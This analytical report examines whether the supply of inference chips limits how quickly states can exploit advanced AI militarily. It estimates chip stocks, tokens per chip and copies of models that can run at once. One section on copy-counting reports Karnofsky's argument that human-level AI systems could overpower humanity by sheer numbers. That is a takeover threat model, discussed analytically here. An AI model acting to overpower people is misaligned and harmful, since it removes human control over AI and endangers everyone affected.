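# Inference compute as a limit on how fast states can exploit advanced AI militarily

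## What the question asks and how to set it up

Inference compute is the computing power used to run AI models, as distinct from the training compute used to build them. A state that has developed, bought or stolen an advanced model still needs specialised chips to use it for reading intercepted messages, searching an adversary's software for flaws, designing weapons or drafting war plans. The chips available for these tasks limit how much of this work the state can do in a day. We can use arithmetic to partly answer how tight that limit is and whether it holds back military gains more than when the state gets the model does.

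### Training, inference and copies

The large language models behind most current AI systems are very long lists of numbers, called weights. In training, a developer runs enormous quantities of text and practice problems through the model and adjusts the weights until the output improves. This occupies a great many chips for weeks or months and produces a file containing the final weights. During inference, which comes after training, chips load the weights, take in some input and compute an output. The input and output are measured in tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. A model reads its input as tokens and writes its answer one token at a time, and every token requires some arithmetic. AI work therefore uses chip time whenever the model runs, and larger jobs use more.

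An operator can load the same model weights onto a thousand groups of chips in different buildings, and each group can handle many tasks at once. Here, a "copy" means one running instance working on one task. All copies have the same skills, but one may be translating radio traffic while another checks computer code. Training a second human expert takes about as long as training the first, whereas a second copy of a model needs only the chip time to run it. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that when training ends, the chips used for it are free to run a large number of copies simultaneously. He adds that this number affects how much impact the new model has on the day it is ready, and that the number shrinks if each copy needs more computing to perform well.

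Training and inference compete for the same hardware. Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford laboratory, argues in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* that serving billions of queries is coming to dominate demand for compute.

Adding up a state's chips requires a common unit, because chips differ in computing power. Analysts convert each type into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power, so a chip twice as powerful counts as two H100-equivalents. The H100 began shipping in late 2022 and became the standard AI chip for the next two years. Nvidia has since released more powerful chips, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the market, also follows chips from Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses this unit to estimate how much compute the leading developers use for research, training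 and inference, separately from how much they own. Estimates for governments should make the same distinction, because governments can own chips they cannot spare and use chips they only rent.

The unit measures computing power but not memory, which also affects how quickly a chip can generate tokens. Nvidia's H200 therefore scores about the same as the H100, even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. The totals are also imprecise, because most manufacturers do not disclose exact sales and Epoch AI has to estimate them from revenue, prices and analysts' reports.

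### Two claims about when military gains arrive

Much writing on AI and national security treats the date of a breakthrough as what matters. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that whoever leads on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will have a decisive military advantage. Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND made a more cautious claim to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) might give its first owner a large advantage through the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon". Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, describe the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover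 advantage as the motive for an all-out race, and propose a strategy for withstanding a rival's gains instead. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, lists the belief in a permanent advantage for the winner of the race among the assumptions in Washington that deserve scrutiny.

The rival claim is that a state's gains from AI depend on how much compute it has. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, argued this in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025). He expected Chinese models to equal American ones within the year but thought this mattered less than people supposed, because a manufacturer with few production lines can build an excellent product but not many copies of it. He compared AI systems to remote employees whose number depends directly on compute. With roughly ten times China's capacity, the United States could field proportionally more of them. Heim was writing about the whole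 economy, however, and a tenfold lead there need not mean a tenfold lead in military planning. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) address the military directly. They expect the balance of economic and military power to track the balance of AI capability increasingly closely, and they regard compute as the input to that capability that governments can most readily influence.

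Most of these writers hold both views to some degree. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that sole possession of superintelligence might make a state as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs, which is the strongest form of the date claim. A page earlier, it says that power will depend both on how capable AI systems are and on how many chips there are to run them. Mitre's testimony also mixes the two views. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers "at the touch of a button". A model could do that only for someone who already had enough chips to run the million programmers.

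In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose measuring a nation's AI power by both the total computing power it can field and the number of models it has in each generation, from the latest back. Similarly, one might judge an air force by the size of its fleet and the age of its designs, since a small fleet of modern fighters can beat a larger fleet of old ones. Clancy and Naugle call their measures notional and do not estimate how much quantity makes up for being a generation behind, which is what a defence planner would most like to know.

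The disagreement is about what happens in the months after a model first exists. If a few thousand copies can finish the decisive job, for instance by finding the one flaw that opens an adversary's command network, chips hardly matter to a state that trained the model itself, because its training chips can run far more copies than that. A state that stole the model may be less well placed. If the job instead takes hundreds of millions of working days of analysis, design and testing, even the state that trained the model has to wait for more hardware. Such a gain is compute-paced, meaning that it arrives when enough chips are available rather than when the model first exists.

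Hendrycks and colleagues also give the best argument that an early date could matter even for large jobs. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, which by simple multiplication equals the pace of a million researchers. If such a workforce sped up AI development tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and a short lead could grow into a long one. The workforce would still need chips to run both the AIs and their experiments.

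### Where the counting of copies came from

Copy-counting started out in a debate about AI as the enemy, with states in the background. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, wanted to show that AI systems of merely human ability could overpower humanity by weight of numbers. He took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing it would take to train and run such a system. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ arithmetic operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy. Dividing one by the other gives

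10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years of running time. Whoever trained the system could spend the same amount of computing again and run several hundred million copies for a year each, more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces.

The inputs are uncertain. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes about a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. Using her central value instead, with the training figure unchanged, reduces the answer to about 30 million. (Using central estimates throughout would raise it, he noted, because the training requirement also goes up.) The answer also depends on what "the same computing power" means. The 10³⁰ operations are a total, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on how fast the chips performed them. If training took a year, the same chips could run about 300 million copies at a time.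 If it took three months, there must have been four times as many chips, and they could run over a billion. These figures assume that the developer still has the chips. A developer that rented them for training would have to pay again to run the copies.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but questions whether it requires so many copies. The same doubt applies to military uses, since some jobs may need very few copies.

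The idea reached a much wider audience through Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he defined "powerful AI" partly as a model whose training resources could run "millions of instances of it", each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The essay supports the figure of millions only with a remark that it matches the computing clusters projected for about 2027. Speed matters as much as number, because a million copies at ten times human speed do the work of at least ten million people. Amodei also noted that extra minds cannot speed up everything, such as experiments that take a fixed amount of time or work that needs data nobody has collected. He compared this to an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots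 once the planes run out.

In January 2026 Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* and applied it to security. He asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of 50 million such geniuses appears. The 50 million is a figure for a thought experiment and does not come from a count of chips.

By then the count had already appeared in writing about armed forces. A 2025 article in the online magazine Freethink, *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world's militaries*, states that the number of AI analysts a military can have "will be directly proportional to the amount of compute it can get". It cites exercises and trials in which targeting software cut the time between spotting a target and approving a strike to under a minute. Faster decisions are a real gain, but they don't test whether the number of analysts is proportional to compute.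 The arithmetic is sound if everything else stays fixed, but most of the difficulty lies in the things it holds fixed: how much of the country's compute the military gets, whether its secure networks can use that compute, and how much each analyst's work requires.

### The equation

Giving each condition its own term turns the proportion into something one can estimate:

**W = C × s × u × e ÷ k**

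- W is the work available, in worker-equivalents, where one worker-equivalent is the AI output that matches one person's working day on tasks the model can do.
- C is the number of chips the state can reach for inference, in H100-equivalents.
- s is the military share, the fraction of that capacity which the armed forces and intelligence agencies obtain.
- u is the usable fraction, the part of the military share that can run on the networks, at the classification levels and in the places where the work is done.
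- e is the number of tokens one chip produces in a day.
- k is the number of tokens the model needs to do one person's working day.

Multiplying chips by tokens per chip per day gives tokens per day, and dividing that by tokens per worker-day gives a number of workers. Ord uses almost the same measure, the "human-days-equivalent of AI work each day". This measure differs from a count of copies because one fast copy may do the work of many people, while a slow one may do less than one person's.

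W is a rate, so a day when the chips sit idle is a day's work lost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note, in warning states against relying on foreign data centres, that AI capabilities cannot be stockpiled. However, some of the products can be stockpiled. A list of flaws in an adversary's software or a finished missile design stays useful for a while, so a state with modest capacity may build up over two years what a state with more capacity gets in two months.

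The running example in this report is a state with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents available for inference. For this state, W = 1,000,000 × s × u × e ÷ k. The figure is plausible. Heim estimated that Huawei could build AI chips with about that much total computing power from dies it had obtained through a proxy company, and in January 2026 Epoch AI estimated the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

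The date of a breakthrough also affects W. Until a model can do a given task, no number of tokens amounts to a day's work on it, so W for that task is zero. When a capable model appears, W jumps to whatever level the chips allow, and the dispute is over whether that level is enough for the purpose in hand. W does not capture work that no number of people could do. If a model has ideas that no human team would ever have, counting it in workers understates its contribution, and the date claim becomes stronger.

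Nobody knows s, u, e and k precisely. Suppose an analyst can estimate each only to within a factor of three either way. If all the errors pushed in the same direction, the answer could be wrong by up to a factor of 81. If the errors are independent, some will offset others, and the typical combined error is nearer a factor of nine. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because e and k both depend on which model the state runs, but careful work might still get the answer to within about a factor of ten.

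An estimate that is accurate only to within a factor of ten can still settle the lopsided cases. As an invented example, an estimate of 100,000 worker-equivalents might have a true value anywhere from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Compute would not limit a task that needs 500 analysts, even at the bottom of that range, but it would limit a programme that needs 50 million, even at the top. Karnofsky's calculation is similarly robust, because 30 million copies, a tenth of his figure of 300 million, would still outnumber the US armed forces more than ten to one. For a task that needs 200,000 workers, the estimate is too rough to show whether compute is the limit, and only better values for the individual terms would help.

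## Counting the AI chips a state can reach

The first term in the equation, C, is the number of chips a state can use for inference. This could mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own, or the chips its government could take over in an emergency. These counts overlap but can differ. The chips in Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, for example, count towards the American total by ownership but not by territory, and it is doubtful whether the US government could rely on them in a war.

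### The world stock

Each count is a share of the world's stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates largely from company accounts. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts with reported revenue from computing hardware, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It splits this revenue among chip types, using the company's remarks to investors, and divides by estimated prices to get the number of chips. For the last quarter of 2024, it estimates that Nvidia sold about 681,000 H100s and H200s at $25,000 each, with a 90% interval of 580,000 to 797,000 chips.

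Other designers disclose less. Google's own chips, called TPUs, are made through a supplier, Broadcom, and their sales are estimated from Broadcom's revenue. Amazon's Trainium chips are the hardest to count, and the known data centres mainly provide a minimum. Chips are converted to H100-equivalents by their peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic, so a seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s, and an A100, the H100's predecessor, as about a third of one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* judges most of its estimates to be within a factor of about 1.5 of the true figures.

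Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The sales total also includes chips since retired, but the stock has grown so fast that old chips make up little of it.

The total is now much higher. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, according to the vendor figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic based on the same measure. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held through 2026, cumulative sales passed 30 million by the end of June and 40 million by the end of September. If it did, and if installation took three to six months, between 30 and 40 million H100-equivalents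 were running in early December.

Epoch AI's catalogue of individual data centres leads to a similar figure. In late November 2026 the catalogue listed 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, enough for about 16 million H100-equivalents at roughly one kilowatt each. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres estimates that the catalogue covers 46% of the world's deployed capacity, which implies a total of about 34 million. The two figures are not fully independent, because Epoch AI calculates that coverage from its own sales data. The coverage could also be anywhere from 30% to 79%, which would put the total between 20 and 52 million. The comparisons below therefore use the 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

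### Three answers for the United States

Customs records and domestic production data show roughly where chips end up. Using these data, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States. Applying that share to 20 million H100-equivalents puts about 14.4 million in the United States. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary of Epoch AI and Federal Reserve data, gives a similar 75%. Estimates based on lists of known computing clusters probably overstate the US share slightly, since the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese cluster figures as a lower bound.

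Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing the same sales among buyers, using company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates. The five largest American data-centre companies, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese customers had just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips. The remaining 24% or so belonged to other buyers, including American firms such as CoreWeave and xAI. American companies therefore owned between 71% and 95% of the stock, or 14 to 19 million H100-equivalents.

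The United States has 72% of the world's AI chips and hyperscalers own 71%, but the similarity between these figures is a coincidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American hyperscalers fairly often build abroad, and it does not track where each owner's chips are. Based on the two percentages alone, as little as 43% of the world's chips could be both in the United States and owned by hyperscalers. The true share is probably much larger, but the ownership data can't show how much larger.

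A state needs more than a legal claim to use the chips it commandeers. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), by the network engineer Sergio Cruzes, distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to monitor and run the machines. A government that seized a foreign company's data centre would have the chips but might lack the staff and software to operate them. Its own companies' sites abroad have willing operators but depend on another country's electricity, networks and defences. A count of chips by ownership would include these sites without accounting for that dependence. Clancy and Naugle recount that on 1 March 2026 Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged another in Bahrain.

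A cautious count of the AI chips the US government could commandeer excludes chips abroad and chips not yet installed. That leaves 72% of the 12 to 16 million chips that were running, or about 9 to 11.5 million.

| What is counted | US total at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips on US territory, running or not | about 14.4 million |
| Chips US companies own anywhere | 14 to 19 million |
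| Running chips on US territory, which the government might commandeer | about 9 to 11.5 million |

The highest count is about twice the lowest. The lowest is the safest one to use for a war, because it includes only machines that already work and that no foreign government can switch off. It is still an upper limit on what the government could take. The military share, s, is the fraction of those chips that the armed forces would get. Because s already accounts for civilian demand, an analyst who also reduces C for civilian demand will subtract the same chips twice.

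### Working back from electric power

Sales records are less useful for a state that buys in secret or makes its own chips. Data centres are harder to hide, because they need substations, backup generators and large cooling plants, all of which show up in satellite images and often in permits. If an analyst can estimate a site's power, the number of chips follows:

**chips = site power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead × cooling overhead)**

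An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Its share of the server's other parts and the networking gear multiplies that by roughly 1.74, a factor Epoch AI takes from a newer Nvidia system. Cooling and electrical losses multiply the total by another 1.2 at the hyperscalers and 1.4 elsewhere. Each H100 therefore needs about 1.5 to 1.7 kilowatts, so one gigawatt supports roughly 590,000 to 680,000 of them.

The power estimate can be very accurate or badly wrong. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha, measured their fans and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook the air-cooled equipment for evaporative towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

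The larger difficulty is knowing which chips a site contains. Clancy and Naugle's model of AI sovereignty uses Epoch AI's data to list the power and H100-equivalents of 11 large sites. Dividing power by H100-equivalents gives about 1.0 kilowatt per H100-equivalent at xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, 2.8 at an Alibaba site in Hebei and 3.1 at a Google site in Oklahoma. The average is about 1.6. A gigawatt could therefore power anywhere from about 320,000 to a million H100-equivalents, and an analyst who assumed that every site had the newest chips would overestimate the capacity of a state running older ones, putting it at up to three times the real figure.

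Some of the model's other assumptions need correcting before anyone borrows them:

- Clancy and Naugle add 14% to each site's power for cooling and other overheads, but their figures seem to include these already. Their data for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, work out at 1.16 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Taking out Epoch AI's 1.4 for cooling leaves 0.83, and Epoch AI's November figures for the site's computing equipment alone give 0.81.
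- They credit each H100 with 4 petaFLOPS, or 4 quadrillion operations a second. Nvidia advertises that speed for a special mode that skips some of the arithmetic, and for most work the figure is half as large. Their figures for each site's operations per second are therefore about twice too high, although the chip counts underneath are unaffected.
- They assume that chips doing inference are in use 40% of the time and then deliver 10% of their theoretical speed, so only 4% of the rated computing power does useful work. (Their worked example gives 40%, apparently because it leaves out the second step.) Whatever the right percentage is, it belongs in e, the tokens each chip produces in a day, and not in C.

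OpenAI has disclosed its power, which provides a check on this approach. It ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Even when the power is known, uncertainty about the mix of chips means the estimate could be off by a quarter or more in either direction, which is still small compared with the threefold spread between sites.

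### How fast the stock grows

Additions that grow by a factor of 2.5 a year double about every nine months. In 2023, when H100 production took off, the factor was roughly six. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant, according to Epoch AI, which suggests they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

If a state's stock of chips grows as fast as the world's, a task that needs twice its present chips becomes feasible in nine months, and one that needs ten times as many in about two and a half years. A military gain limited by compute would take this long to arrive if neither the model nor the military's share of the chips changed. More efficient models would shorten the wait, and so would better inference hardware, though a count in H100-equivalents captures only part of the hardware improvement. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's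 capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6 times.

Several physical limits could lengthen the waits. AI chips need a fast type of memory called high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make almost all of it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes this memory as perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. The same companies supply memory for smartphones, cars and games consoles, and in 2025 demand for AI chips pushed up prices in all of those industries. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the leading processors and joins them to the memory, a step called packaging. A war over Taiwan would therefore stop most growth in the stock of AI chips just when governments most wanted it, leaving states to fight with roughly the chips they already had.

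Finished chips also need electric power. Cruzes points out that operators can install computing equipment much faster than utilities can build substations or authorities can grant permits. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a 2.5-fold annual increase in computing still requires about 1.8 times as much power each year. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had tens of gigawatts of capacity by late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York state. Three more years of growth at that rate would multiply this almost sixfold, and any chips the grid could not supply would stay in warehouses.

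The same arithmetic applies to a state whose grid is full. It could still replace old chips with new ones, but C would rise by at most about 40% a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for electric power has doubled every ten months. More efficient chips account for the difference.

### A middle power

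Figures for smaller states are much less reliable. Voronoi gives the United Kingdom 120,000 H100-equivalents from about 52,000 chips, and France 2.4 million from nearly a million chips. France's figure cannot be for working hardware, because MUFG puts the entire European Union below 5% of the world's capacity, or less than a million H100-equivalents, at the end of 2025. Voronoi's total for its ten leading countries is 79 million, about four times what manufacturers had sold by then, so its data probably include planned sites.

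The British figure is easier to believe, though it may have the same fault. It implies that the average chip in the country is as powerful as 2.3 H100s, so most of them would have to be the latest models. If correct, the figure is 0.6% of the world stock and about a twelfth of Colossus 2. Britain's other two counts could be lower. Any chips in the country that American cloud companies own would not count as British-owned, and the government could commandeer them only if it could also keep them running. For a state in this position, access to an ally's data centres may add more to C than anything it could build in a year or two.

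### Chips left over from training

The counts so far include chips used to train new models. Clancy and Naugle assume that training recently took nearly 70% of AI data-centre capacity, and they expect the balance to shift towards inference over the next five to ten years. It may already have shifted at OpenAI, which Epoch AI estimates used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users and the rest for research and development, including training.

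A whole country probably devotes a smaller share of its AI chips to training than OpenAI does. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute used about 6 million of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide. If all five split their chips as OpenAI did, their research and training took up a fifth to a quarter of the worldwide total. Much of the rest was already doing inference of some kind, such as choosing which posts and adverts people see.

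The running example assumes 1,000,000 H100-equivalents available for inference. If half of a state's chips are free for inference, it must be able to reach 2 million in total. These would need about 2.2 gigawatts at the 1.1 kilowatts each that OpenAI's figures imply, and would cost around $66 billion at the typical cost Epoch AI gives of $30 billion per gigawatt. If training takes 70% of the chips, the total rises to 3.3 million. A government willing to halt all training could manage with 1 million, fewer than Colossus 2 holds, but its models would stop improving.

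With 30% to 50% of its running chips free for inference, the United States had a C of between about 2.6 and 5.8 million at the end of 2025, well above the example's 1 million. A state that could reach 2 million chips, roughly China's total at that date, would match the example if half of them were free for inference. Britain, with half of its 120,000 free, would have 60,000, or 6% of the example's figure.

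## Converting chips into tokens

A rough value for e, the daily output of one chip in tokens, follows from the speed of the chip and the size of the model. For each token, the chip multiplies every active parameter (a weight the model uses for that token) by a number and adds the result to a running total. That makes about two arithmetic operations, or FLOP, per active parameter. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which contain far more weights than they use for any one token, and only the active ones count here. The formula is:

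**tokens per second = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation ÷ FLOP per token**

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical computing power that does useful work. An H100 can in theory perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Suppose the example state, with its 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, achieves 10% utilisation and runs a model with 200 billion active parameters, which needs 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Then:

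1,000,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 ÷ (4 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁸ tokens per second

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the state gets about 43 trillion tokens a day, and e is about 43 million.

Leading developers seldom disclose how large their models are, so outsiders have to guess. For OpenAI's GPT-5, Epoch AI assumed 50 to 300 billion active parameters and a utilisation of 5% to 30%, which gives a range of 14 million to 518 million tokens per chip per day. In a separate estimate based on the number of ChatGPT messages, Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 was generating about 20 trillion tokens a day in 2025, on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s. That is about 42 million per chip, assuming an average of 4,000 tokens per message.

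### Reading, writing and batching

The formula treats all tokens alike, but a chip processes the tokens a model reads much more efficiently than the tokens it writes. When a model reads a prompt, the chip loads each weight from memory once and applies it to many tokens together, so its speed is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to load the weights again for every new token. Its speed is then usually limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data out of its memory.

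Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from a simple case in which one chip holds the whole model. The time to write a token is the larger of two quantities:

- **memory time** = size of the weights in bytes ÷ memory bandwidth
- **arithmetic time** = 2 × parameters × requests served together ÷ peak FLOP per second

An H100 with a bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes a second takes 21 milliseconds to load the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each. When the chip serves a single request, it has to load the weights for each token, while the arithmetic for that token takes only 0.07 milliseconds. It therefore generates about 47 tokens a second and leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle.

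Operators get around this by batching, which means serving many requests together so that each weight, once loaded, is used for all of them. In this example the two times are equal at about 300 requests. Adding requests up to that number raises total output with almost no delay, but beyond it total output stops rising and every user waits longer.

Real systems fall short of this ideal, partly because large models are spread over many chips that have to exchange results. Erdil finds that, at practical speeds, utilisation is three to five times lower when a model is writing than when it is reading. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, he puts it at about 17% for writing and expects 50% or more for reading. A 10% average is therefore reasonable for work that involves a lot of writing, including the long chains of reasoning that current models produce before they answer. It is probably too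 low for sifting intercepted messages, where the model reads a lot and writes little.

Batching also requires enough simultaneous requests to fill the batch. A public chatbot has enough at nearly all hours, but a headquarters that keeps its own server for 20 analysts does not. If each analyst has one request running, a chip that could serve 300 requests at once produces about a fifteenth of its potential output.

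### Long contexts

A model's context is the text it is working with, including what it has written so far. Most models store intermediate results for each token of context in a KV cache, which the chip also has to load every time the model generates a token. Batched requests can't share this loading, because each request has its own cache.

Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a French model with 123 billion parameters. Its cache takes about 360 kilobytes per token, so with a context of 100,000 tokens the chip must load 36 gigabytes for each token it writes. An H100 can do that about 92 times a second. This caps e at roughly 8 million tokens a day, unless the operator uses techniques that write several tokens per load. The simple formula, with 10% utilisation and the H100's 16-bit speed, gives 35 million.

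Newer designs shrink the cache. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, needs only about 60 kilobytes per token, so slow long-context writing takes roughly one-sixth as much chip time as with Mistral's model. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model released in 2026, goes further, compressing earlier text into a summary of fixed size in most of its layers. Long contexts still take a lot of chip time, however. Wccftech reports a test in which Nvidia's GB300 chips peaked at 226 tokens a second each on long-context work with a DeepSeek model. If a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, that is again about 8 million tokens per H100-equivalent per day.

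The caches must also fit in memory alongside the weights, and a chip that runs out of memory must serve fewer requests at once or move caches to slower storage. The GB300 has 50% more memory than Nvidia's earlier GB200 but about the same 8-bit speed, so the two count as almost the same number of H100-equivalents. Yet SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, measured up to 2.83 times as much output from the GB300 system as from the GB200 system on a large DeepSeek model. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) proposes an index for Epoch AI that adds memory and communication between chips to the usual count of operations. The 4.6-fold yearly growth in agent capacity mentioned earlier is based on this index. Because computing power grew more slowly, the average H100-equivalent did about 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of that year as at the start.

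Agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks in many steps, create a counting problem too. At each step, an agent goes back over everything it has read and done. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes recorded coding sessions in which the median input was 140,000 tokens. In the median case, up to 99.2% of the input could come from a cache, leaving only about 1,100 tokens to process afresh. The terms k, the tokens per worker-day, and e therefore have to count tokens in the same way. If an analyst counts all 140,000 in k but uses an e that covers only newly processed tokens, W will come out far too small.

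### What chips achieve in tests

Measured results provide a check on the 43 million figure. MLPerf is a set of standard tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. StorageReview reports that in version 6.0, 288 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, the type used in GB300 systems, ran DeepSeek-R1 at 2.49 million tokens a second when they could process requests in any order. The rate was 1.56 million in "server" mode, where requests arrive unpredictably and users expect prompt answers. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) gives 2,787 written tokens a second per chip for the same model on a cluster of 96 chips.

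DeepSeek-R1 has only 37 billion active parameters, so the last column of the table scales the results to the example's 200 billion, assuming that output is inversely proportional to active parameters. It counts each Blackwell Ultra chip as 2.5 H100-equivalents and each chip in the 96-chip cluster as one.

| Test with DeepSeek-R1 | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per day per H100-equivalent | Scaled to 200 billion active parameters |
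|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf, any order | 8,661 | 299 million | 55 million |
| MLPerf, server mode | 5,400 | 187 million | 35 million |
| 96-chip cluster | 2,787 | 241 million | 45 million |

The example's 43 million is in the middle of these figures. But all three come from well-tuned systems under full load, and the Blackwell chips can use 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks. A state with older chips, uneven demand or less skilled engineers would get fewer tokens. For agents working through very long files, 10 million would be a safer starting point.

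### Trading copies for speed

An operator can make each copy faster by serving fewer requests at once, but total output falls steeply. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes two results that MLCommons published in November for Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin. With 1,536 requests at once, the system generated 48,929 tokens a second in total, or 32 per user, and some users waited more than nine seconds for their first token. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens a second, five times as many, but total output fell by a factor of 61, to 804.

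SemiAnalysis found a similar pattern with its continuously updated benchmark, InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX). In one configuration, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output about 30-fold, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. If the example state's 43 trillion tokens a day came from slow bulk processing, a similar increase in speed would cut them to about 1.5 trillion.

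Adding chips speeds up a single copy of a model only up to a point, because the more chips share the model, the longer they spend waiting for one another. Beyond that point, each added chip slows the copy down. Erdil calculated that DeepSeek-V3 would reach its top speed, about 215 tokens a second, on 14 H100s. Better software has since raised the top speed. SemiAnalysis measured 494 tokens a second on the Chinese model GLM-5 with a program called TileRT, which devotes a server of eight Nvidia B200 chips to a single request. If the example state's capacity were all B200s, it would have about 400,000 of them and could run at most 50,000 copies this way.

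### The AI 2027 compute forecast

The best-known calculation of this trade is in *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, in which a leading company hands its research over to AI systems. The forecast covers AI research rather than military work, but the number of chips happens to match the running example. Dean projected that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and that the leading company would use about 15 million of them. The company would run AI researchers on 6% of its chips, or roughly 1 million. The share stays small because the AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, which take another 35%.

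The hardware side of the forecast has held up so far. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025 and 40 million by the end of 2026, which is close to estimates based on chip sales.

To get from chips to copies, Dean counts memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. He assumes that by 2027 the company has designed its own inference chip, with 100 times the computing power of an H100 and 200 times the bandwidth. For 1,000 of these chips and a model with 10 trillion parameters, he works out two extremes:

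- **Many copies.** Each chip holds the whole model, which takes up 5 terabytes, and has 11 terabytes left for caches. That is room for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each. The 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies, and each copy writes 45 tokens a second.
- **Few copies.** Ten chips share each model and serve ten requests. The 1,000 chips run only 1,000 copies, but each writes 1,350 tokens a second.

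The fast copies run at 30 times the speed of the slow ones but produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens in total.

Dean expects the company to choose something in between. He assumes that by the last quarter of 2027, AI-driven research has shrunk the best model to 2 trillion parameters and the company runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second each. His summary gives the higher figure that people usually quote, about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second each. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about two and a half times as many tokens per second as his detailed figures imply.

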